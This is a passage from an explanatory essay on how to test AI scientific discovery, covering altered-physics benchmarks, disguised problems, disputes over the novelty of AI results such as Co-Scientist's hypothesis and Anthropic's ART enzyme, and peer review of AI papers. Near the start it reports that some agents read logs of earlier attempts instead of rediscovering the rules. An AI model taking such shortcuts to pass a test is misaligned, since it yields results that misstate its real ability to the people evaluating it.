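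In the first versions, some agents that could see logs from earlier attempts tried to read them instead of rediscovering the rules. The researchers didn't regard this as cheating, since old logs are relevant evidence, but it meant that the runs were no longer independent, so they now isolate each run. They also worry that if language models help to design the worlds, the rules may be easy for language models to guess.

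### A law of gravity with the wrong exponent

ARIA keeps its rules secret so that they don't enter the training data of future models. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) publishes its rules, so readers can examine an example in detail. It changes operators or exponents in 12 laws of physics to make 108 new ones, adjusting the units of a constant each time to keep the equations consistent.

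In Newton's law of gravity, the force between two masses falls with the square of the distance between them. In one altered version, it falls more slowly:

F = C *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*^1.5

The agent knows that it is looking for a law of gravity and that the laws may differ from ours. It chooses the two masses and the distance, and the simulator returns the force. It has up to ten rounds, with up to 20 measurements in each. A sensible agent could proceed as follows:

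1. It sets both masses to 2 and the distance to 4. The force is 0.00003337.
2. It doubles the distance to 8. The force falls to 0.00001180, which is 2.83 times smaller. Newton's law would make it four times smaller. Since 2^1.5 is 2.83, the exponent appears to be 1.5.
3. It doubles the distance again and gets the same factor, which supports a fixed exponent.
4. It doubles each mass in turn. The force doubles both times, so it is proportional to each mass.
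5. It calculates C from any of the measurements and gets 0.00006674.
6. It predicts the force for a very different case, two masses of a million at a distance of 1,000. The formula gives about 2,110.5, and the simulator agrees.

A harder version replaces *m*₁*m*₂ with (*m*₁ + *m*₂)². If both masses start at 1, doubling one multiplies the force by 2.25, and doubling that mass again multiplies the force by a further 2.78. No single exponent fits both increases, so the agent has to abandon the idea that each mass contributes a separate factor. BACON's rules for multiplying and dividing the original quantities would not be enough.

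GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that doesn't reason at length before answering, tried the easier version twice. Without a programming tool, it made the measurements in steps 1 and 2 and then submitted Newton's inverse-square law anyway. With Python, it noticed that the inverse-square law didn't fit, tried 71 exponents between 0.5 and 4, and found 1.5.

Zheng and colleagues score each answer in two ways. First, an LLM judges whether the formula has the right form, ignoring the values of physical constants such as C. It agreed with human experts 98.3 per cent of the time. The second score measures how well the formula predicts new measurements. For each measurement, a program adds 1 to the predicted and true values and takes the difference between their logarithms. The score is the square root of the average squared difference, so lower is better.

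The prediction score depends heavily on which measurements the examiner chooses. In step 1, the inverse-square law with the same C predicts half the true force, but the error is only about 0.00002 because both forces are so small that adding 1 hides the difference. In step 6, it predicts 66.7 instead of 2,110.5, and the error is 3.4. The wrong law would therefore get an almost perfect score on a test made up of small forces.

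Each law also appears inside simulated experiments that don't show the relevant quantity directly. To find an altered law for the speed of sound, for instance, an agent chooses a gas, its temperature and the distance to a wall, and the simulator returns the echo time. The agent knows how the echo time depends on the speed, so it can calculate the speed from it. The table shows the percentage of correct formulas from agents without a programming tool.

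| Model | Easy laws, measured directly | Hard laws, measured directly | Easy laws, complex experiment | Hard laws, complex experiment | All 324 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 72.9 | 40.3 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 69.4 | 62.5 | 16.7 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 2.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 5.8 |

These are 2025 models, and the best current ones are much more capable, but the results still show where the difficulty lies. GPT-5 was almost as good at finding hard laws as easy ones when it could measure the force or speed directly, but its accuracy on hard laws fell by more than half when it had to work through a complex experiment. The measurements were also free of noise. Adding a tiny amount of random noise, at a level of 0.0001, reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12 to 16 per cent.

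### Knowledge that helps and knowledge that misleads

Zheng and colleagues tested whether three models could guess the altered laws without any measurements. None got a single law right, even when told that the law differed from the real one. When asked for an altered law of gravity, GPT-4.1 changed the exponent of the distance to 3, but in the correct answer that exponent was 1.5 and the product of the masses was squared.

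They ran the same check on an older benchmark that disguises real equations by rearranging them. One question asks for the mass of an oscillating object in terms of its energy, frequencies and amplitude, instead of the familiar formula for its energy. GPT-4.1 got 35 per cent of the benchmark's questions right without seeing any data. A model that knows the original equation can do the algebra, so rearranging the equation disguises it poorly.

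The blind check didn't include GPT-5 or any of the other top-scoring models, and it can only rule out guessing the exact answer. An agent still has other prior knowledge, including that forces often depend on powers of distance, that it should change one quantity at a time, and which real law the examiner started from. The easy laws are only one or two changes away from real ones.

The results of PySR, the symbolic regression program that Yin allows in two of his tests, show roughly how far an agent could get without prior knowledge. On directly measured laws, PySR found about as many correct formulas as the models that don't reason at length, or more, but far fewer than any model that does. The stronger models therefore did more than a general search for formulas could.

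Prior knowledge can also make an agent worse. Zheng and colleagues describe two attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash to find an altered law of heat. In the real law, the heat needed to warm an object is its mass times its specific heat capacity times the change in temperature. In the altered law, the heat capacity had an exponent of 2.5. Without a programming tool, the model noticed that doubling the heat capacity multiplied the heat by about 5.7, and worked out the exponent. With the tool, it tested simple alternatives such as squaring the heat capacity, ran out of ideas and submitted the real law, which its data had already ruled out.

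Across all the tasks, the tool lowered this model's accuracy from 50.6 to 40.9 per cent, although it helped weaker models with their arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues suspect that stronger models used it to refine an early guess instead of considering new ones, but they regard their evidence as suggestive. ARIA found something similar when its agents had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible alloy. Being able to write code did not automatically help the agents much, and some wrote elaborate searches that ran out of time.

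Falling back on the textbook is a failure of reasoning, but it is unusually harmful in an altered world. In ordinary research, a physicist who suspects a mistake in data that contradict a well-tested law is usually right. A model could therefore do worse in an altered world than in a real laboratory because it knows a lot of physics. Comparing a model's results in real and altered worlds would show how large this effect is. Some newer benchmarks include both, among them *SciGame* (2026) and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026).

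An examiner can also vary how much prior knowledge the model has about the task. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) introduced simulated physics problems that allow this. If an agent found a law when the inputs were called "mass" and "distance" but not when they were called "x" and "y", the names must have helped.

A more basic problem is that NewtonBench published a complete list of its altered laws in October 2025, so a model with a knowledge cutoff in 2026 may have been trained on them. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) still ran hundreds of trials on its tasks with recent Gemini models. Anyone can make new laws by the same method, which would solve the problem for a while. ARIA's secrecy offers longer protection, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the rules are fair.

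### Hiding the names of real discoveries

A disguised problem is based on a real discovery but is worded to keep the model from recognising it. AInstein, a framework from 2025, extracts the research problem from a machine-learning paper, leaves out the paper's solution, and asks a language model to propose one. A model trained on the paper might still recall the solution. Whoever writes the problem statement also knows the solution and can easily include a hint.

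*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measures how much names affect a model's answers. A model with 20 billion parameters was given two rival explanations and asked to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory. One historical case paired relativity with Lorentz's ether theory. Another paired quasicrystals, whose atoms form an ordered pattern that never repeats, with Linus Pauling's view that they were ordinary crystals grown together. The researchers also made up two episodes as controls. The model was given each episode with its normal names, with every name and symbol replaced, and with both the names replaced and the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data removed. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

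| Episode | Normal names | Names replaced | Names replaced, statistics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or dust dimming distant supernovae | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two made-up episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that on these five episodes the model behaved as though it was recalling the answers rather than judging the theories. The made-up episodes complicate this explanation, because the model can't have read how they turned out, yet it did much better on them with names than without. Ordinary words may have given it useful clues about what each theory meant. The 60 trials also provide less evidence than 60 different questions would, because the model answered the same five questions 12 times each.

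Removing the names may even make the task unfair. Somebody who doesn't know that Lorentz's *t′* relates to time can't conclude, as Einstein did, that it is the time moving clocks show. The researchers could check this by giving the renamed versions to physicists who don't know the source. If the physicists also did no better than chance, the model's failure would be weak evidence of poor judgement.

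Relativity was the exception, and the model got it right every time. The researchers attribute this to the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2), which is the γ in Lorentz's formulas when speeds are measured as fractions of the speed of light. Its algebra is recognisable whatever letters are used. An examiner could replace the expression with a table of numbers, but a model that fitted a formula to the table would find the same expression and recognise it. The most famous discoveries are therefore the hardest to disguise, and the Einstein Test and Hassabis's test both use them.

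### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Sendhil Mullainathan, Keyon Vafa and two colleagues avoided prior knowledge by training a model only on orbits. This is the model that predicted planets' paths accurately but showed little tendency toward Newtonian mechanics.

The model was a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, trained on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If it had already learned something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough.

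Its force predictions were poor. The team used symbolic regression to find the formula that best fit them in each of five samples of solar systems, and got a different formula each time. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples when applied to the predictions of a simple program given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the method could find the law if the predictions followed it.

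The team also tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data certainly included Newton's law. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with a number for ten of them, and had to fill in the other numbers. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. This was in effect a disguised problem, and the result suggests that hiding a single label can keep a model from using a law it was trained on. The test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025.

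*From Kepler to Newton*, a reply from Stanford (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), shows that the orbit model's failure depended on how its designers had set it up. The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word. At the start of training, the model had no information about which intervals were close together. It learned only a rough map of space, and without an accurate map it couldn't compute distances or a force that depends on them.

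Liu and colleagues gave their model ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. To get from there to Newton's law, they let the model see only the most recent positions. If *r* is a planet's position and *a* its acceleration, then over a short time step Δt

*r*(next) ≈ 2*r*(now) − *r*(previous) + *a*(Δt)²

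A model can continue the curve of a planet's orbit without computing the acceleration if its input covers a long stretch of the orbit. When the input was limited to the last two positions, the model had to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, and it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

So the original result doesn't show that transformers can't learn such laws. But a new form of the prepared-data objection applies to the Stanford result. Liu and colleagues chose the restriction that worked because they already knew that Newton's law needs only the last two positions. Someone studying an unknown phenomenon would have to try many restrictions and decide which of the resulting models had learned a real law.

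### What the examiner has already decided

Albert and NewtonBench test parts of discovery that BACON and AI Feynman never had to attempt. An agent has to decide what to measure next, infer a rule from the results and give up a hypothesis that fails.

But the examiner still makes many of the important choices. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that the relevant variables in each NewtonBench task are already known. The agent chooses values for the masses and the distance, but it doesn't have to discover that these matter and colour doesn't. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real researchers have to conceive and build their apparatus, whereas the agents receive it ready-made.

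Some tests leave more for the agent to do. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses simulated rooms. The first has three balls that obey ordinary physics and a grey tile that does nothing. Each of the next 14 rooms changes one physical law. The first room is a good control because any strange law an agent reports there is false. DiscoveryWorld, a virtual environment from 2024, goes further by making agents carry out a whole investigation, from forming hypotheses to acting on their conclusions, though its designers still set the problem.

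New concepts are harder to test. Every law in NewtonBench uses the same quantities as the real one, combined with 14 standard mathematical operations, so an agent never needs to come up with a concept like the electric field. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives examples from particle physics that would be difficult to reproduce in any simulator of this kind. In one, physicists had found a particle that seemed to consist of three identical quarks in the same state, which quantum theory forbids. They proposed that quarks have an additional property, now called colour, that makes the three different. The idea came from a contradiction in the theory, before there was experimental support for it. An agent that can only run experiments and fit formulas to the results has no opportunity to make that kind of discovery.

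Scoring by comparison with a hidden formula can also wrongly fail an agent that uses new concepts. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) instead scores forecasts of experiments that the agent hasn't seen. The agent can then use any concepts that work, but the examiner has to choose what it must forecast, because otherwise an empty theory can score well. For example, *Null Controls* describes 129 chaotic systems by a single number that is always zero. The number's future values can be predicted perfectly, and the description passed a standard test of simplified models on 124 of the systems.

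No rule in these worlds is more important than any other. Albert's rules, for example, all count equally, and nothing else in science depends on them. Kepler's third law mattered because it helped lead to a theory that also explained falling objects and the tides. Examiners could build a simpler version of this into an invented world by making several regularities follow from one deeper law. An agent limited to one answer would then have to choose the law that explained the others.

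## How can anyone tell that a result is new and that the AI found it?

An invented law has no importance outside its invented world. A prospective test requires a real discovery instead, but it works only if the result is new. An examiner has to find out whether there is prior art, whether the system had access to it, and how much people contributed.

A system passes a rediscovery test if it reaches an old result without access to it, but that result isn't new. Even when a result is new, the decisive idea may have come from the person who wrote the prompt. Announcements by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 all led to arguments about whether the results were new, whether the AI had found them, or both.

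### The Erdős problems that were already solved

Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand mathematical problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks which are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already answered the questions. "Open" on Bloom's website meant only that he was unaware of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

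GPT-5 had found the prior art itself, so nobody had to investigate whether it had access to it. This was useful, since an old paper may solve a problem in passing and in different terminology. But an examiner who assumed that every problem on the website's list was unsolved, and gave a point for each correct solution, would have recorded ten false passes.

A Google DeepMind team took more care in early 2026, when it ran a Gemini system on 700 problems that the website marked as open. The team reported answers to 13, of which five seemed new and eight were already in the literature. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data and nobody recognises the source.

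### How many results that look new are new?

Even if a search for prior art catches 90 per cent of old results, almost half the results that look new may be old. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 correct results, of which 100 are new and 900 have prior art. The search misses the prior art for 90 of the 900, so 190 results look new, but only 100 of them, or 53 per cent, are.

More generally, if a share *n* of the results is new and the search misses a share *m* of the prior art, then the share of apparently new results that really are new is

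*n* / (*n* + *m*(1 − *n*))

This assumes that the search never labels a new result as old. The table shows how much the answer depends on both numbers.

| Truly new, out of 1,000 | Prior art missed | Results that look new | Share of those that are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 109 | 9% |
| 100 | 10% | 190 | 53% |
| 100 | 1% | 109 | 92% |
| 500 | 10% | 550 | 91% |

A second search would help a lot if it missed different papers. If it caught 90 per cent of the old results that the first one missed, only nine would remain. But both searches may miss a paper that is behind a paywall or in an unexpected language.

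A literature search can't find unpublished work. If 45 of the 900 old results exist only in somebody's drafts, even a perfect search of everything in print would leave 145 results that look new, and 31 per cent of them would be old.

The miss rate also depends on the problem. If hundreds of mathematicians have tried to prove a conjecture, they would almost certainly have heard about an earlier proof, so AI proofs of famous conjectures raise few doubts about novelty. Far fewer people would notice that somebody had already described a particular family of viral enzymes.

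### A match with an unpublished hypothesis

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of Gemini-based agents that propose research hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tested it on a question his group had already answered in work it had not yet published.

Penadés's group wanted to know how the same stretches of DNA, called cf-PICIs, had got into very different species of bacteria. cf-PICIs can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, and they spread with the help of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. A cf-PICI packs itself into a head of its own but uses a phage's tail, and a given tail fits only certain bacteria.

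*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system took two days and received "only minimal background information". Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use the tails of many different phages, which lets them enter more kinds of bacteria. Penadés's group had found this in its experiments. Penadés told the BBC that he had asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and that the company said it didn't.

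This test design is clever because the examiner knows the answer, as in a rediscovery test, but the answer isn't in print. However, critics pointed out that the background included a paper that Penadés's group had published in 2023. Its title says that a widespread family of these elements "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". Anyone who had read it already knew that cf-PICIs take tails from phages, and only had to add that the phages could be of many kinds.

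That step still had value, because the group had not taken it in 2023. According to New Scientist, the researchers had assumed that a cf-PICI could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell. The AI may have reasoned its way past this assumption, or it may have overlooked it. Penadés told the magazine that everything had been published, "but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together.

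So Co-Scientist probably didn't have access to the answer, but it did have most of the information needed to reach it. The prepared-data objection to BACON also applies, because Penadés already knew the answer when he chose the question and the background reading. He and his colleague Tiago Costa also co-authored Google's paper.

A fairer test of the difficulty would give the same background to microbiologists who hadn't heard about the result. If most of them proposed the same hypothesis within an hour, the match would be much less impressive.

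The system's four other hypotheses may be more informative. Penadés told the BBC that all four made sense and that his group had never thought of one of them, which it was now investigating. His laboratory therefore had no unpublished answer that could have leaked. If experiments confirmed that hypothesis and a search found no prior art elsewhere, it would be stronger evidence of discovery than the system's match with the group's unpublished result.

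### The repeats beside a viral enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a result from its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credited the discovery to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

About 950 Claude agents spent some 21 hours searching for unusual *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One report described an enzyme from jumbo phages, which are unusually large phages. Its gene sits next to a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

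The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody has shown that ART edits anything. In the laboratory, Anthropic's scientists found that an infected cell copies the repeats into separate short pieces of RNA, so the repeats probably have a function. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active, and they don't know what the system does for the phage.

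Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and Anthropic claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner. So when anyone else noticed the repeats matters more than when they first saw the enzyme.

### What the Copenhagen researcher alleged

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) cites a New York Times account in which Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He first came across them in 2022, and he said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published none of this, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude.

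Mestre told the Times he was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

In October, Mestre told CNN that the two findings were "essentially the same". According to Recul, he didn't claim that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work and said he couldn't show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

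Anthropic's reply about transcripts doesn't answer this later point, because an expert can know about a system without reading anybody's private chats. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that many people in the field knew about these systems. A scientist who had heard about them at a conference could have pointed the agents towards reverse transcriptases in jumbo phages without copying anything. Anthropic's answer to this is its statement that its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work.

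For a test of discovery, who found the result first matters much less than whether Claude had access to the earlier finding. If Mestre's team found the repeats first but that information never reached Claude, then Claude independently found something that specialists considered worth years of study. The result would not be new, but it would still be good evidence of ability. If the information reached Claude through its training or prompt, Claude could have passed the test without discovering anything.

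Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from the agents' session transcripts. The transcripts show that Claude identified the ART family by reading its DNA and recognising the unusual repeats, according to Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues in Anthropic's technical report on the search, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The researchers also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA.

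The model could plausibly have found the repeats just by looking at the sequence, since they are visible to anyone who does. But something it had learned could still have made it more likely to look there or to report them.

Anthropic could test this by planting artificial repeats next to other enzymes and running the search again. If the agents reported the planted repeats about as often as the real ones, readers would have little reason to suspect that the agents already knew about the real ones. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose knowledge cutoff fell before Mestre's team first discussed the repeats with Claude.

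### Measuring what people contributed

Anthropic's descriptions of the human role vary. Its announcement limits the role to the initial prompt and the laboratory work, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report is more precise, and the work divides roughly as follows.

| Part of the work | Who did it, by Anthropic's account |
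|---|---|
| Choosing reverse transcriptases as the subject | People |
| Collecting the enzymes and selecting candidates | Claude agents, without human intervention |
| Noticing the repeats | A Claude agent |
| Reviewing the agents' 20 reports | People |
| Analysing ART further | People directed the analysis; Claude wrote and ran the code |
| Laboratory experiments | People |

Claude contributed most to noticing the anomaly. People chose the broad question, ran the experiments and helped to recognise that the result mattered. The agent did call the DNA beside the gene "spectacular", which suggests it recognised something unusual. An examiner would want to know what the agents wrote about the other 19 candidates, because the word is weak evidence if they called most of them spectacular.

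It is harder to measure how much people contributed to a result than to establish that they contributed at all. One sentence in a prompt can matter more than a month of laboratory work if it contains the key idea, so counting hours or messages would give a poor estimate of how much the system did by itself.

A better method is to remove a contribution and run the search again. Google could run Co-Scientist ten times with the 2023 paper and ten times without it, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the system proposed the right hypothesis in eight of the runs with the paper and one of the runs without it, most of its success would depend on that paper. Anthropic could tell its agents to look for anything unusual in phage DNA, without mentioning reverse transcriptases.

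Gottweis and colleagues come close to such a comparison in their search for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. In one round, oncologists received 30 of the system's top suggestions and helped choose five to test. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. In another round, the system drew up its list without expert feedback or other outside input, and had to avoid drugs with any earlier laboratory evidence of working against the disease. Experts picked three drugs from that list, and one worked.

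The first round's success rate, three out of five, was better than the second's one out of three, but one more success in the second round would have reversed the order. The second round's task also demanded more novelty. People selected the drugs in both rounds, so neither shows how well the system's own first choices would have done.

These drugs also show that novelty comes in degrees. One of the three successful drugs in the first round, binimetinib, had already shown limited effect in a clinical trial in leukaemia patients. Co-Scientist proposed using it in patients who had not yet had treatment. The successful drug in the second round, KIRA6, blocks a protein that other researchers had already considered as a target in this leukaemia. Co-Scientist noted this in its own review and rated the idea as moderately novel. That rating seems about right, but a yes-or-no search for prior art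 could only classify the idea as new or old.

### When two people find the same thing

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made at about the same time. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, for example, both arrived at natural selection. When researchers share the same literature and instruments, many of them can take the same next step. A match between Claude and a Copenhagen laboratory is therefore not, by itself, strong evidence of copying.

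Dated records can settle whether someone found a result independently, as they did in the dispute over calculus. Isaac Newton developed his version first but published late, and his supporters accused Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz of taking the idea from him. Leibniz had seen some of Newton's unpublished work in London in 1676. But his dated manuscripts show that he had worked out the essentials in the autumn of 1675, and historians now accept that he did so independently. The Royal Society investigated at the time and found for Newton, who was its president and largely wrote the report.

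The record is less clear for the rediscovery of Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity. Hugo de Vries published the laws in 1900, 34 years after Mendel, and said he had worked them out before reading Mendel's paper. Historians still disagree about whether he had. A person's memory of when they had an idea is weak evidence, and a language model's account of where it got an idea would be even weaker, because the model has no reliable record of what was in its training data.

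Some AI systems do not have this problem. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI, David Silver describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Over 40 days it came up with the corner openings that human players had developed over centuries. It later dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study. Since AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, it must have found the familiar openings independently. Expert players could recognise the unfamiliar ones as new because they knew how people played.

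A language model has been trained on much of what its human rivals have read. If 50 copies of the same model propose the same idea, that is much weaker evidence of independent discovery than if 50 scientists with different educations propose it, because the copies may all have got the idea from the same page in their training data.

### What evidence would settle it?

A dated log serves the same purpose as Leibniz's manuscripts. It should contain everything the system received and produced, including its searches, the files it opened and the results of its programs. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI keep a record linking each experimental result to the hypothesis that led to it. This would make it much harder to invent a hypothesis after seeing the data and present it as a prediction.

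The log should also include every instruction that people gave and every run they abandoned. A company might try a hundred prompts, improving them after each failure, and publish only the last one. The final transcript would show an AI working alone, even though people had used the earlier attempts to teach it where to look. Somebody outside the company should keep a copy of the log so that nobody can alter the record later.

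Finding out what a model learned in training requires a search of the training data, because logs don't show it. Usually only the developer can do that search. Searching for the DNA sequences, or the database entries that contain them, would work better than searching for a name. Anthropic's data could contain a full description of the system under the name "jumbotron", which a search for "ART" would miss.

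Mestre's drafts and Anthropic's training data are both confidential, but the two sides could give them to an independent auditor. The auditor could first check when the team wrote the drafts and whether the drafts describe the same repeats and partner gene. If they do, the auditor could search for them in the training data. A match would show that the model had access to the information, though not that it used it. If the search found nothing, that would support Anthropic, but the search could have missed a paraphrase.

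A sealed prediction shows that someone had an idea by a certain date. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram and revealed the solution two years later. Today a researcher can run a document through a *hash function*, which turns it into a short code, and publish the code. Changing even one letter of the document would change the code, and nobody can practically recover the text from the code. When the researcher later releases the document, anyone can check that it produces the same code.

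Sealing shows when a text existed, but not whether a person or a machine thought of it. Somebody could also seal a thousand predictions and later open only the correct one, so the researcher has to say in advance how many there are and eventually open all of them.

Sealed documents could also turn Penadés's experiment into a proper test. Suppose 100 laboratories deposited unpublished findings with a neutral organisation, along with the questions they had started from. Other specialists, who didn't know the answers, would choose the background reading. An AI would then get the questions, mixed with some that nobody had answered. This would give a success rate instead of one striking match that Google had reason to publicise. But a laboratory that had used the model being tested to help draft its paper could not take part, and eligible laboratories are becoming harder to find.

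Finding unpublished prior art will always depend partly on asking people. Anthropic had shown its work to Feng Zhang, a leading CRISPR researcher, who called it "genuinely intriguing" and worth further investigation. If Shipman is right about how many people knew of these systems, asking ten specialists on phage enzymes might have revealed the overlap before the announcement.

### Should the system get the credit?

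Some critics object to naming a machine as the discoverer. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* contrasts AI companies' presentation of their systems as discoverers with the view that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools. On that view, Claude is a tool, like a microscope or a supercomputer. Similarly, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that these systems are very good at "grunt work" when experts direct them. He noted that four of the technical report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

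Yoon and colleagues argue that the system did more than an ordinary tool. A person using a microscope still has to notice that something looks odd. A conventional program for searching DNA databases finds only the features its designers specified, and a human expert can notice something unexpected but can't read billions of sequences. According to the report, Claude identified an anomaly that nobody had told it to look for, in a collection far too large for a person to inspect.

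This is a good argument for crediting Claude with noticing the repeats, provided that the records are complete and nobody had hinted at the repeats. The view that science is a collective activity doesn't really contradict it, because particular members of a group can still make identifiable contributions. Röntgen used glass tubes and a glowing screen that other people had developed, and he still gets the credit for pursuing what he saw.

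It is a weaker argument that Claude discovered an enzyme system. One biologist, in a post that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed, wrote that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. CRISPR's history partly supports this. Researchers in Osaka reported its repeats in 1987, but experiments didn't show that the repeats belong to an immune system until 2007, and biologists didn't turn that system into a gene-editing tool until 2012. The Osaka group deserves credit for seeing the repeats, and Claude may deserve similar credit for ART, but whoever works out what ART does will have made the larger discovery.

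## Can scientists' judgement of AI papers and ideas serve as the test?

A complete log can show that an AI found a new result by itself, but somebody still has to judge whether the result is good. Scientists usually do that by reading each other's work. Asking them to read an AI's papers or ideas the same way comes closest to Turing's imitation game.

Turing's interrogator could ask questions and follow up on evasive answers, whereas a reviewer mostly has to rely on the finished paper. So a system that can't explain something it did is more likely to get past a reviewer than past an interrogator.

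### What blind review can detect

In blind review, reviewers don't know who wrote the paper, so a reviewer who distrusts machines can't mark it down for that reason. Reviewers can also spot unclear arguments, missing comparisons and conclusions that go beyond the experiments, because these are visible in the paper itself.

A mistake in the code often isn't visible in the paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks its reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. A paper also doesn't show how many worse papers the system wrote first.

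Reviewers also disagree a lot. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. For example, if two committees each accept 250 of 1,000 papers and have 125 of those in common, each rejects 125 papers that the other accepts, or half of the other's accepted papers. They therefore disagree on 250 papers, a quarter of all submissions.

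Some reviewers have a language model do part of their work. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference detected 506 reviewers who had used a language model after agreeing not to, and rejected 497 submissions as a result. ICLR (2026), another leading conference, also flagged reviews that a language model had probably written. A test meant to measure scientists' judgement can therefore end up measuring a language model's judgement of another model's work.

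### How Sakana's AI Scientist writes a paper

The best-known attempt to pass this test is The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes blind peer review as "an AI scientist Turing test" and perhaps the fairest test of the system's work.

The system does machine-learning research, where the experiments are computer programs. The version that entered the test works as follows:

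1. A language model proposes research ideas on a given theme. It searches a database of scientific papers and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. It writes a simple program to try out an idea, runs it and fixes any errors.
3. It tunes the program's settings, carries out the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method one at a time to see which of them matter.
4. At each stage it tries several variants in parallel. Another model checks the charts, and a language model picks the best variant to take into the next stage.
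5. It repeats the chosen experiments with different random starting values to see how much the results vary.
6. It writes the paper, searches for work to cite, and has an automated reviewer score the result.

People contributed before and after these steps. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Scientist-v2* that the system first produced about twenty ideas on the theme of the workshop they had chosen. They then changed the prompt to ask for practical applications, in fields such as agriculture and public health, and got about twenty more. They picked three ideas, had the system write several papers on each, and submitted the best paper on each.

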